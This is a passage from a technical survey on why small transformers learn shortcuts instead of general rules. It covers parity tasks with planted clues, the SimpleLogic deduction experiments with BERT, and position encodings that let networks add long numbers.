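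If the planted clue were always right, the network could keep growing more confident, and the pull towards the rule would shrink towards zero. At r = 0.9 the starvation is partial. The pull falls from 0.5 to 0.18, and half of what remains comes from the 10% of examples that contradict the clue. Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large parameters. This limits how confident the network can become through one feature and leaves more of the gradient for the others.

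### Why exceptions may not correct the error

Training often fails to correct a model's reliance on a shortcut, even when the shortcut is wrong in some training examples, as the planted clue is in a tenth of them. This happens even on easy tasks, where the real feature is always right and simple to use. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two causes in linear classifiers, a statistical skew and a geometric skew.

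The statistical skew arises early in training, when all examples contribute about equally to the gradient. If a clue with the values +1 and −1 agrees with the answer with probability p, the first steps increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 at p = 0.9. Later steps counteract this skew, but the gradients are small by then, so the clue's share of the output shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The share left at t = 1,000 would not halve until t = 1,000,000.

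To test whether this also happens in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a clue that agreed with the answer and one with a clue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. This added no new images, so it could change only how much each group influenced training. The networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the clue, for both handwritten digits and photographs.

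The geometric skew arises because separating many examples by the real feature requires larger weights than separating a few. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the clue for the majority of examples and the real feature only for the minority where the clue fails. Given enough time, gradient descent on separable data moves towards the solution with the smallest weights for a given margin, so the classifier ends up relying to some extent on the clue.

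In the parity task at r = 0.9, only about 1,640 of the 16,384 training examples contradict the clue. A network could follow the clue, memorise these exceptions and bring the training loss close to zero without learning the rule. Nagarajan and colleagues show that linear classifiers do not rely on the clue in their easy tasks when both skews are absent, but they expect deep networks to fail in further ways. Their results apply to parity only by analogy, because no linear classifier can compute parity from the numbers themselves.

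How much the exceptions count against the shortcut also depends on how many there are. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. The best solution is the one that needs the fewest bits in total to describe the function and correct its predictions on the training data. A network that follows the planted clue at r = 0.9 needs about 0.47 bits of correction per example, or about 7,700 bits for the whole training set. The rule is the better solution if its description is less than about 7,700 bits longer than the shortcut's.

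More data increases the saving, so it can favour the rule over a clue that has exceptions. The earlier point about larger samples from the same source still holds for a clue that is always right. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as the best compressor. They also predict that less data is sometimes safer, because it keeps a network from learning complex but unreliable clues.

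This account predicts that the rule is most worthwhile at r = 0.5, where the clue does not help predict the answer and the rule would save all 16,384 bits. It does not predict whether gradient descent can find the rule.

### What the networks learned

The table gives the share of runs in which Chou and Hoang's networks, trained with a weight decay of 0.1, reached 100% on the adversarial set.

| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
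|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

For the smallest networks, a more reliable clue made success less likely, as the theory suggests. At r = 0.9, none of the 30 runs ever got more than 3% of the adversarial examples right. Chou and Hoang found that the gradients from the two groups of examples pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, with the contrary group's gradient 8.8 times as large. This fits the calculation above, which says the ratio should be q/(1 − q) for a network that uses only the clue and has confidence q. A ratio of 8.8 corresponds to a confidence of 90%, and the ratio of 2.4 measured at r = 0.7 corresponds to 70%.

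The two-layer networks showed the reverse trend. At r = 0.9 they too began by following the clue, with almost perfect accuracy on agreeing examples and near-zero accuracy on contrary ones. In most runs with two heads, accuracy on the contrary examples later rose to 100%, after anywhere from a few hundred epochs to more than 10,000. In these runs, the networks also stopped concentrating their attention on the largest number. On one sample input at the end of training, it received 22% of the attention in successful runs and 62% in the others.

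Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. Once the network handles the examples where the clue is right, their gradients become small, and the examples where the clue is wrong dominate the total gradient. A network with two layers can then learn the rule in its second layer while the first still follows the clue. In a one-layer network, the rule and the shortcut would have to share the same parameters.

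The larger gradients of the contrary examples cannot be the whole explanation. Whenever training settles at r = 0.9, the total gradients of the two groups must cancel. The contrary examples are outnumbered nine to one, so their average gradient must be about nine times as large. This is also true in the one-layer networks, which stay trapped. Moreover, the pull towards a ready-made rule signal would be stronger at r = 0.5, yet the two-layer networks fail there.

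The measurements also allow another explanation, compatible with the first. At r = 0.5, the parity of any single number doesn't help predict the answer, so the network doesn't benefit directly from learning to tell odd from even. At r = 0.9, the clue makes that distinction useful. Chou and Hoang measured how well the attention heads encoded parity, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. The two-layer, two-head networks reached 0.80 at r = 0.9, when their attention was most closely tied to the size of the numbers, but only 0.29 at the corresponding point at r = 0.5.

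The clue may therefore have taught these networks part of the rule. That cannot have been enough, because the one-layer, one-head networks reached 0.74 at r = 0.9 and stayed trapped. One could test this explanation by training a network to recognise odd numbers and then giving it the task at r = 0.5.

Results from a variant with three possible answers fit both explanations. The network had to find the remainder when the sum was divided by 3, and the clue was the first number's remainder. None of the two-layer networks succeeded when the clue was right a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Of those with two heads, 90% succeeded when the clue was right half the time, and 93% when it was right only 15% of the time. A clue that is right 15% of the time also carries information, because it makes one of the three answers unlikely.

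These results have several limits:

- The networks are tiny, with vectors of 64 numbers and at most two layers.
- The analysis of gradients and attention is correlational. Chou and Hoang did not strengthen or weaken the gradients of one group to see whether the outcome changed.
- With a weight decay of 0.4, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached 100% at r = 0.9, but 15 of them later fell back almost to the level of the shortcut. Only 6 kept the rule.
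- The benefit of a second layer did not appear in every task. When the clue was the remainder of the largest number after division by 3, one-layer networks did best, with a success rate of 50% against at most 27% for two layers.

Zero successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, but the difference between 0 and 23 successes is far too large to be due to chance variation between random seeds.

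### Balancing the data

The usual advice for data with a misleading clue is to balance the agreeing and contrary examples. In subsampling, researchers discard agreeing examples until both groups are the same size, which would leave about 3,280 of the 16,384 examples at r = 0.9. In reweighting, they keep every example but count each contrary one nine times. Either way, the initial pull towards the clue disappears, and a network that uses only the clue can do no better than chance. Sagawa and colleagues proposed a related method in 2020. It minimises the loss on whichever group the network currently handles worst, and adds strong regularisation to keep the network from memorising the small group.

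The experiment with the duplicated images supports this advice, since the networks trained on balanced copies relied less on the clue. The parity results seem to contradict it, because balancing moves the data towards r = 0.5, where the two-layer networks had their lowest success rates.

The conflict is narrower than it appears. At r = 0.5 the data contain no usable clue from the start, so the runs that failed there failed because parity is hard to learn, not because they learned a shortcut. Parity gets harder to learn as the strings of bits get longer, and removing a misleading clue by balancing the data does not make the rule easier to find.

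Results on an easier version of the task support this reading. With numbers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, the two-layer, two-head networks learned the rule in all ten runs at every value of r, including 0.5. The one-layer, one-head networks also did better on balanced data in the main experiment (33% against 0%).

Chou and Hoang did not run subsampling or reweighting, so their results do not show how these methods would compare. They also did not try balancing the data after the network had learned the clue. If the clue teaches the network part of the rule, training in that order might combine the advantages of both kinds of data.

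Balancing has other limits. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can harm accuracy for some groups even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group may be more complex for a network than another. Balancing also requires knowing the clue, and some clues cannot be removed from the data, as the section on logical deduction explains.

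### Diverse data without counterexamples

Training data can also steer a network towards the rule even when no example contradicts the shortcut. Kawata, Song and colleagues studied this with a copying task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025). Each sequence contains a trigger symbol twice, and the network has to reproduce the symbol that followed it the first time. The general solution is an induction head, an attention head that finds the earlier occurrence and copies the symbol after it.

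In every training example, ℓ irrelevant symbols came before the first trigger and another ℓ came between the first pair and the second trigger, so the symbol to copy was always in the middle. With ℓ = 3, for example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5. A network could get every training example right by copying the middle symbol, without looking for the trigger. For the test, Kawata and colleagues moved the first trigger so that copying the middle symbol gave the wrong answer.

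The outcome depended on how much ℓ varied in training. A link from position 9 to position 5 is useful only for ℓ = 3, and ℓ = 4 requires a separate link from position 11 to position 6. The induction head, by contrast, gains strength from sequences of every length. Kawata and colleagues compare the two with the max-sum ratio,

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with a given ℓ. The numerator measures the strongest single link between positions, and the denominator measures the induction head. Each share is divided by ℓ because longer sequences give a weaker signal at the start of training.

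If all sequences have the same ℓ, R is 1. If ℓ takes the values from 3 to 8 equally often, R is 0.27, and for the values from 13 to 18 it is 0.20. Longer sequences therefore lower R even when the number of different lengths stays the same. Kawata and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer learns the general solution when R is below one threshold and fails on some test sequences when R is above another. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger symbols, because the signal for the induction head is divided among them.

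Longer sequences also need more computation. The mixture that satisfies the condition with the least computation includes each length in proportion to ℓ, up to the number of triggers. With four triggers, the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 would appear in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4.

The proof covers a heavily simplified case. Each of the network's two parameter matrices gets one gradient step, and the input at each position already includes the previous symbol, which a normal transformer usually needs an extra layer to work out. Kawata and colleagues therefore also trained three-layer transformers using standard training. More varied lengths again raised accuracy on the altered sequences, although the transition was less sharp. These transformers used absolute position encodings, and the theory does not yet cover relative ones.

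Diversity helps in the copying task because the gradient moves the network toward the rule from the first step, so weakening the competing shortcut is enough. In the parity task, the gradient gives the rule no such early support. Removing the clue at r = 0.5 eliminated the shortcut, but it also left the two-layer networks with no easier feature to start from.

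## Logical deduction: high accuracy on broad data without the rule

Chou and Hoang had to plant the clue in their parity task, but clues appear in logical deduction problems even if nobody puts them there. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2022 with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT processes a whole problem at once and, in their experiment, answered true or false without writing any steps. They trained it on hundreds of thousands of deduction problems, and it solved almost all new problems from the same generator. On problems from a second generator, it often did little better than guessing, although the logic and the range of possible problems were the same.

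### SimpleLogic

Zhang and colleagues called their task SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts about a person called Alice and some if-then rules, and asks whether a further statement about her follows. A small example:

- Facts: Alice is frail. Alice is calm.
- Rules: If frail, then grumpy. If grumpy and calm, then patient. If patient and rich, then proud.
- Query: Alice is patient?

A procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It applies each rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the first round, "frail" gives "grumpy". In the second, "grumpy" and "calm" give "patient", so the answer is true. "Proud" never follows, because nothing establishes that Alice is rich. In SimpleLogic, a statement that does not follow counts as false. The depth of a true statement is the number of steps in its shortest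 proof, which is two for "patient". For a false statement, the depth is how far one has to search before every attempted proof fails.

The full problems have a depth of up to 6 and use 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. Each problem has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions. The adjectives' usual meanings don't matter, so a person can be both grumpy and patient.

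Zhang and colleagues first chose parameters for BERT by hand to check that it is large enough for the task. In their construction, the first layer turns every rule into a record with four entries, three for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each entry has 63 numbers that identify the adjective and one that holds its truth value. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, dummy conditions that are always true fill the remaining entries.

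The later layers carry out forward chaining, one step per layer. Attention matches each condition with the records that have the same adjective as their conclusion, and copies the truth value. The copied value lies between 0.8 and 1 if a record has established the condition, and between 0 and 0.2 if none has. The layer adds up the three values and uses the sum s to set the rule's conclusion to

10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

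Three true conditions add up to at least 2.4, so the output is 1. If any of them is false, the sum is at most 2.2 and the output is 0. With BERT's twelve layers, this construction solves every SimpleLogic problem up to depth 10.

BERT therefore has the capacity to solve SimpleLogic, even when a trained model fails. But the construction does not show that training can find parameters that solve it, or keep them once found. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors. He started with a transformer whose parameters solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, and found that further training on instances of the same problem can leave it unable to solve the problem exactly.

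### Two ways of drawing the same problems

If every possible problem were equally likely, more than 99.99% would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other sampling methods. Rule-Priority sets the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules first, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then computes the answer by forward chaining. Label-Priority first assigns the answers, randomly making each adjective true or false of Alice, and then draws facts and rules that agree with them. For example, if "calm" is true and "rich" is false, it cannot draw the rule "If calm, then rich". Both methods can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, but with different probabilities.

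With each method, Zhang and colleagues generated 80,000 problems at each depth from 0 to 6, or 560,000 in all, and set some aside for testing. They trained BERT for 20 passes through the data. The table shows its accuracy on new problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
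| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Unfamiliar length or depth cannot explain these failures, because both training sets covered all seven depths and the same range of sizes. Label-Priority problems are not too hard for BERT either, since it solved 99.0% of the deepest ones after training on Label-Priority data. The network trained on that data also did worse on Rule-Priority problems of depth 2 than on those of depth 6. If it had been unable to carry out enough steps, the deeper problems would have been harder.

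After training on both kinds of data, BERT scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture. Its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed Label-Priority slightly, so that problems tended to contain more alternative proofs (last row of the table). They write that they found no evidence that adding more sampling methods would lead the model to learn to reason. However, they tried only one mixture of two methods, which is little evidence about mixtures of ten or a hundred.

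### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, because every earlier proof still works. This property is called monotonicity. In the example about Alice, adding "If calm, then rich" would make "proud" follow, but no new rule could stop "patient" from following. With the same facts and query, more rules can therefore only make "true" more likely. The number of rules will be a clue to the answer in any sample of problems unless the sampling method counteracts this effect.

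In the Rule-Priority data, the answer was true in about half of the problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. A network can count rules much more easily than it can chain them, and networks tend to learn easily computed features first. True answers also become more common as the number of rules grows in Label-Priority data and uniformly drawn problems, but the percentages differ. A network that has learned this relationship from one data set will therefore misjudge it in another.

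The number of facts is a clue for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues also describe a less obvious clue, the branching factor, which is the average number of adjectives per statement:

(number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules).

The length of a rule includes its conclusion, so the example about Alice has a branching factor of (2 + 8) / (2 + 3) = 2. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so a higher branching factor makes the answer "true" less likely.

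*Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) reports a similar problem in models trained to judge whether a set of English sentences is consistent. The models tended to overfit to patterns from the problem generator's settings and did not learn to check consistency in general.

### Balancing out one clue

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues removed this clue from the Rule-Priority data. For each number of rules, they discarded problems with the more common answer until half the answers were true. This removes many problems when the clue is strong. Only about 170 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules had the answer "false", so balancing them would leave 339 problems, compared with 6,822 for 38 rules. To keep the original spread of sizes, Zhang and colleagues had to generate 5.6 million problems, ten times as many as they needed. Even then,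 they balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules, which make up about 90% of the data.

A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on Label-Priority problems of depth 6, up from 57.3%. Training on Label-Priority itself gave 99.0%, so removing this clue closed about a quarter of the gap.

The network trained on the original data also did worse on the balanced problems, with 88.3% at depth 6 instead of 95.5%. Zhang and colleagues argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this, because the balanced problems are a selection from Rule-Priority data. But the selection contains a larger share of problems in which many rules fail to prove the query, and these could be harder for other reasons. The network trained on balanced data also scored lower on the balanced problems, with 94.4% instead of 97.0% on the original ones. So perhaps a third of the 7.2-point drop comes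 from greater difficulty, and the rest is still evidence that the network relied on the number of rules.

### Can all the clues be removed?

Zhang and colleagues argue that it is computationally infeasible to remove many clues at once. If a share P of the answers in some group of problems is true, balancing the group keeps a fraction 2(1 − P) of it. The original sample must therefore be 1 / (2(1 − P)) times as large as the sample that remains. Combining clues pushes P closer to 1 and raises the cost:

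| Group of Rule-Priority problems | Share of true answers | Problems needed per problem kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These figures are for one combination of values, and other combinations can be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues describe the growth as roughly exponential, based on only three points.

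The calculation assumes that researchers generate complete problems and discard the surplus. Choosing the query last takes less computation. A generator can use forward chaining to work out everything that follows from a set of facts and rules, then choose with equal probability whether to ask about a statement that follows or one that does not. Unless every statement follows, the answer is then true half the time for any given facts and rules, so the number of facts, the number of rules, the branching factor and every other statistic that ignores the query no longer predict the answer. György and colleagues balanced the answers in their own version of the task this way, taking the query from the true statements with probability one half.

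Some clues involve the query and remain after the coin toss. For example, a statement is more likely to follow if many rules have it as their conclusion. Researchers could remove this clue by generating problems in pairs that differ in a single condition. If the rule for "patient" becomes "If grumpy and rich, then patient", the statement no longer follows, but the problem still has the same number of facts, rules and conditions, and the same number of rules with "patient" as their conclusion.

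Such methods can remove several known clues with little computation, which weakens the argument that removing clues takes too much computation. They cannot remove every statistic that predicts the answer, because the text of the problem determines the answer completely. They also cannot remove clues that nobody has thought of, so this part of Zhang and colleagues' argument remains. But training data may not need to be free of all clues if the remaining ones are harder to learn, or less useful, than the rule.

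Some evidence for this comes from a simpler task. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers that receive a graph (points connected by arrows) and have to name the next point on a path from a start to a goal. The task is equivalent to finding a proof with rules that have one condition each. The researchers generated the graphs so that known heuristics were useless and every search distance was equally common. They measured this distance by the lookahead, roughly the number of steps a network must search ahead to choose correctly.

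A six-layer network trained on 883 million freshly generated examples was almost perfect on new problems. It was also almost perfect on graphs from two other generators, so it passed the kind of test that BERT had failed. A network trained on ordinary random graphs did badly at longer distances, partly because such graphs rarely require a long search.

Even with the carefully built data, the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing beyond. Networks also had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and neither additional parameters nor written intermediate steps removed the difficulty. These failures concern the range over which a network can search, and they can occur without a misleading clue.

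Theory also suggests that the choice of data matters. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then backtracks. The network writes out each step and generalises to graphs it did not see in training. The proof requires specially arranged training data and an idealised form of gradient descent.

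### How much coverage guarantees

Rule-Priority gives every SimpleLogic problem some chance of appearing in the training data, but 560,000 examples cover only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. György and colleagues show that even uniform sampling can leave a rule undetermined. In one of their examples, the input is two binary numbers, and the rule is either "the first is larger" or "the first is at least as large". The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million random pairs of 20-bit numbers.

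György and colleagues prove that any learning method needs a minimum number of examples to tell such rules apart. If d is the probability that the two rules disagree, then with fewer than 1/(2d) examples, the method has at least a 1/4 chance of failing to identify at least one of them. For the 20-bit numbers, the threshold is about 524,000 random pairs. A training set almost as large as the one used for BERT could therefore contain no example that distinguishes the two rules.

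The theorem explains how rare errors can persist despite large and varied data, but not why BERT scored 57.3% on the deepest Label-Priority problems. A network that differed from the rule on only one problem in a million would have scored close to 100% on those problems, unless the ones it got wrong were common in Label-Priority data. BERT's answers must have differed from the rule's on a large share of the problems that Label-Priority tends to produce.

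### Repeating the experiment with newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested one type of model, trained it for a fixed number of passes over its training data, and had it answer without writing out its steps. In the closest later replication, György and colleagues instead used a ten-layer transformer that wrote its output one token at a time, and trained it on a continuous supply of new Rule-Priority problems. One version learned to give only the answer, and the other learned to write out the forward-chaining steps first.

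The version with written steps scored 100% on Rule-Priority and 99.9% on Label-Priority, or about two errors in 2,048 test problems. The problems had the same depths as the original ones but were smaller, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules. The version that gave only answers did much worse with both sampling methods, whereas BERT had done well on the method it was trained on. This may be partly because choosing the queries by coin toss removed several clues that BERT could use, but the two networks also differ in design.

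So the original conclusion held for a newer model that answers directly, but the gap between the two sampling methods nearly disappeared when the model learned to write a proof. György and colleagues point out that the result is still not exact and argue that researchers should aim for correct answers on every input instead of high average accuracy. A later section examines written working as a remedy.

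In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to write forward-chaining steps for Rule-Priority problems. It did well with names used in training but still failed when one or more names were not. The network had learned never to write the unused names, so it skipped them or replaced them with familiar ones. Training had also made the vectors for the unused names nearly identical, so the network could hardly distinguish them.

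The network failed here because part of it had received no useful training, much as the sixth place had received none in the addition networks with absolute position encodings. Unlike in BERT, no clue pointed to the wrong answer. Lazić and colleagues largely solved the problem by keeping the vectors fixed at their random starting values, or by resetting them repeatedly during training. Adding a mechanism to copy names from the input improved accuracy further.

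Two other studies change the training method or the network. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. On a chain-following task, a transformer trained on examples of at most four steps also solved longer ones. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, restrict which positions attention can use. They report that this is often enough for almost perfect results on Boolean tasks (those with true-or-false inputs) when training omits part of the input space. Neither study uses SimpleLogic, but both suggest that the failure is not inherent to transformers.

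Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, tested deeper problems modelled on SimpleLogic. They fine-tuned BERT and three other models on 40,000 problems of depth 0 to 7 and tested them up to depth 11. Average accuracy fell from about 90% on the shallowest problems to 50% on the deepest. It fell by almost five percentage points per step over the first few depths, so the models had not mastered even the depths they were trained on, perhaps because they had far fewer examples than Zhang and colleagues used. On a second test set, which used random strings of characters in place of the adjectives, average accuracy dropped to about 50% by depth 4.

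Roy and colleagues also tested large commercial models without fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-5, which writes intermediate steps before it answers, scored 100% on both test sets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with adjectives and about 65% with random strings. The study did not compare two sampling methods at the same depths, so it does not repeat the test that BERT failed. But GPT-5's scores show that by 2025 a general-purpose model could solve such problems well beyond the depths that Zhang and colleagues used, even with random strings.

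## Addition in small transformers trained from scratch

The number of rules in a logical deduction problem is a clue to its answer. Sums of random numbers contain hardly any clues of this kind, because counting the symbols doesn't reveal the digits of the answer. Even so, small transformers trained only on addition failed for years on sums longer than those in their training data. They improved once researchers changed the notation and the way the network marks positions. In 2023, networks trained on numbers of up to 5 digits could add 15-digit numbers, and in 2024, networks trained on up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers. It is debatable how much of the addition rule these networks learned and how much their designers supplied.

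### Matching digits and carries

To write one digit of a sum, a network has to find the two digits in that column and determine whether there is a carry from the column to the right. The adding is easy because two digits and a carry have only 200 combinations, all of which appear in training. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, regard finding the right digits as the main obstacle to longer sums.

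Ordinary notation makes both jobs harder because the leading digit comes first, and it can depend on all the other digits. In 457 + 46 = 503, replacing the 7 with a 3 changes the answer to 499, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digit of the first number. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* includes a lemma that any procedure that writes the leading digit first needs all the digits of both numbers from the start. A procedure that begins with the units needs only the two digits in the column and the carry to write each digit.

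Digits with the same place value also get farther apart as the numbers get longer. The units digits are three positions apart in 457+46 and four apart in 457+146. If the second number had 100 digits, they would be 101 positions apart.

### Four ways to write a sum

| Notation | Text for 457 + 46 = 503 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 457+46=503 |
| Reversed output | 457+46=305 |
| Reversed output and zero padding | 457+046=3050 |
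| All numbers reversed and padded, with index hints | a7b5c4d0+a6b4c0d0=a3b0c5d0 |

Reversed output lets the network start with the units. The carries do not appear in the text, but the network can recover each one from the column it has just completed. A column passes on a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its two digits. In the tens column of 457 + 46, the digits 5 and 4 add up to 9, but the answer has a 0 there. The column must therefore have received a carry and passed one on, so the hundreds digit is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. In general, with columns counted from the right,

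sₖ = (aₖ + bₖ + [sₖ₋₁ < aₖ₋₁ + bₖ₋₁]) mod 10,

where aₖ and bₖ are the two digits in column k, sₖ is the answer digit, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Five digits from two neighbouring columns are always enough, however far a carry has travelled. This removes the difficulty that defeated the two-column network described earlier.

In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) found signs of this method in a trained one-layer network. One attention head concentrated on the two digits of the current column, and another on the three digits of the previous column. Attention patterns alone do not prove that the network combined the digits in this way.

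Reversing the answer's digits also helps on sums no longer than those seen in training. On sums of up to three digits, *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* reports that networks using ordinary notation levelled off at slightly over 85% accuracy, even with 10,000 training examples. Networks trained on reversed answers went from failing to adding perfectly as the number of examples rose from 1,000 to 4,000.

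Zero padding makes both numbers the same length and the answer exactly one digit longer, so the length of the input determines where the answer ends. Index hints mark the columns with letters. After writing the letter b, the network has to find the two earlier b's and use the digits that follow them. An induction head, described earlier for the copying task with trigger symbols, can do this kind of lookup. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues introduced the hints in 2023, in the same paper as their counting experiment. They attributed the benefit of such formats to the shorter program the task then requires, a theory discussed in the section on parity.

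The extra columns in longer sums also need hint symbols. Zhou, Alon and colleagues therefore used an ordered set of 102 symbols and started each training example at a random point in it, so that even short sums included the symbols a long sum needs for its hundredth column.

### From failure to 100 digits

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) focused mainly on notation in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*. Their model failed to learn five-digit addition when its vocabulary contained chunks such as "32", and it struggled even when every digit was a separate token. It succeeded on numbers of up to 60 digits when each digit came with its place value, as in "3 10e1 2" for 32. Jelassi and colleagues group this work with studies that draw training and test numbers the same way, so the 60-digit result does not measure length generalisation. They call previous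 results on numbers longer than those in training disappointing.

The networks in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* show that the reversed format achieves little alone. One network, trained with reversed output on numbers of one or three digits, could not add two-digit numbers. Some of the training numbers were longer than that, so extra length cannot have been the cause. A likely cause is the distance between matching digits, which is always one more than the length of the second number. That distance was two or four in training but three in the test. A second network, trained on numbers of up to seven digits in ordinary notation, failed on eight-digit numbers.

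Jelassi and colleagues then got networks trained on 5-digit numbers to add 15-digit ones by replacing absolute position encodings with relative ones. To test whether relative encodings helped by making it easier to pass carries between neighbouring columns, they tried addition without carries, in which 99 and 35 give 24. Again, only the networks with relative encodings succeeded on longer numbers, so carries were not the deciding factor. When the networks with absolute encodings failed, they nearly always got the five leftmost digits right, which are the places that training had covered.

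They also tried sums modulo 100, where only the last two digits of each number matter and the answer never gets longer. Here even a network with absolute encodings scored 73.3% on 10-digit numbers. During training, the digits of the answer improved one place at a time with absolute encodings, while with relative encodings all but the first and last improved together, as one would expect if the network used the same computation for every column.

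In 2024, Zhou, Alon and colleagues reached 100 digits after training on numbers of up to 40 digits, with an accuracy above 98% in the best of ten runs. They combined reversed numbers and index hints with two techniques for marking positions. One is an encoding called FIRE, which changes the attention score between a token at position i and an earlier token at position j by the amount

b(i, j) = f(ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i))), where ψ(x) = log(cx + 1).

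Here f is a small neural network, and c and L are learned numbers. No earlier token is farther away than the start of the text, so the fraction given to f stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is.

The other technique, randomised positions, gives the tokens random increasing position numbers during training instead of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The numbers come from a range larger than any test will need. A short training sum can then contain tokens at positions 12, 95 and 140, so the network trains on high position numbers.

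Without index hints, none of the encodings worked beyond 40 digits, and FIRE did badly even on 40-digit sums. Zhou, Alon and colleagues also found that networks that had learned 10-digit sums but failed on 11-digit ones often added digits next to the correct ones. Writing each pair of matching digits side by side did not help, because the errors moved to neighbouring places in the answer. Errors were about as common in sums with carries as in sums without. These results support the view that the networks could add but mixed up the columns.

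### Encodings built around columns

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, encoded each digit's column in its position embedding. Their Abacus embeddings count digits from the start of each number. They write all numbers with the units first, so the units digits of both numbers and of the answer get the same position vector, as do the tens digits, and so on. The input needs no extra letters or zero padding.

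With Abacus embeddings, the count of digit positions starts at a random value between 1 and 100 during training and at 1 in tests. Because the training numbers have up to 20 digits, this trains the position vectors up to about 120, and the networks could add numbers of up to about 120 digits. McLeish and colleagues tested sums longer than those in training, with up to 100 digits per number. Averaged over three runs, an ordinary transformer with Abacus embeddings scored 92.9%, and a modified design that reuses its layers scored 99.1%.

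Cho and colleagues developed position coupling at the same time, applying the same idea to padded numbers and reversed answers. In 457+046=3050, with a starting number of 6, the digits of each addend get positions 6, 7 and 8. The four digits of the reversed answer get 8, 7, 6 and 5, so all three units digits share position 8. The starting number varies randomly during training so that every position vector gets some training.

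The table compares how far networks extended with this scheme and with the combination of FIRE, randomised positions and index hints.

| Longest training numbers | FIRE and index hints | Position coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits |

The columns use somewhat different standards. Cho and colleagues required a median accuracy above 95% over repeated runs, and their encoding allowed at most 200 digits in these tests. They also used the loss on 200-digit sums to choose which version of each network to keep. Their results therefore show that training passes through solutions that work at 200 digits, but someone with only short sums could not have selected those versions this way.

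Cho and colleagues constructed a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that uses coupled positions to add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of its vectors. For d = 64, the limit is more than eight million digits. The construction proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. Without any position encoding, a one-layer network cannot distinguish 12+34 from 13+24, because both contain the same symbols. At best, such a network gets 6.2% of three-digit sums right.

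Networks with one to five layers generalized to longer numbers about equally well. Those with six layers did slightly worse, though the best of them were still almost perfect at 200 digits. Cho and colleagues suspect that larger networks more easily learn a shortcut that fits only the training lengths, but they did not test this.

### What the seed decides

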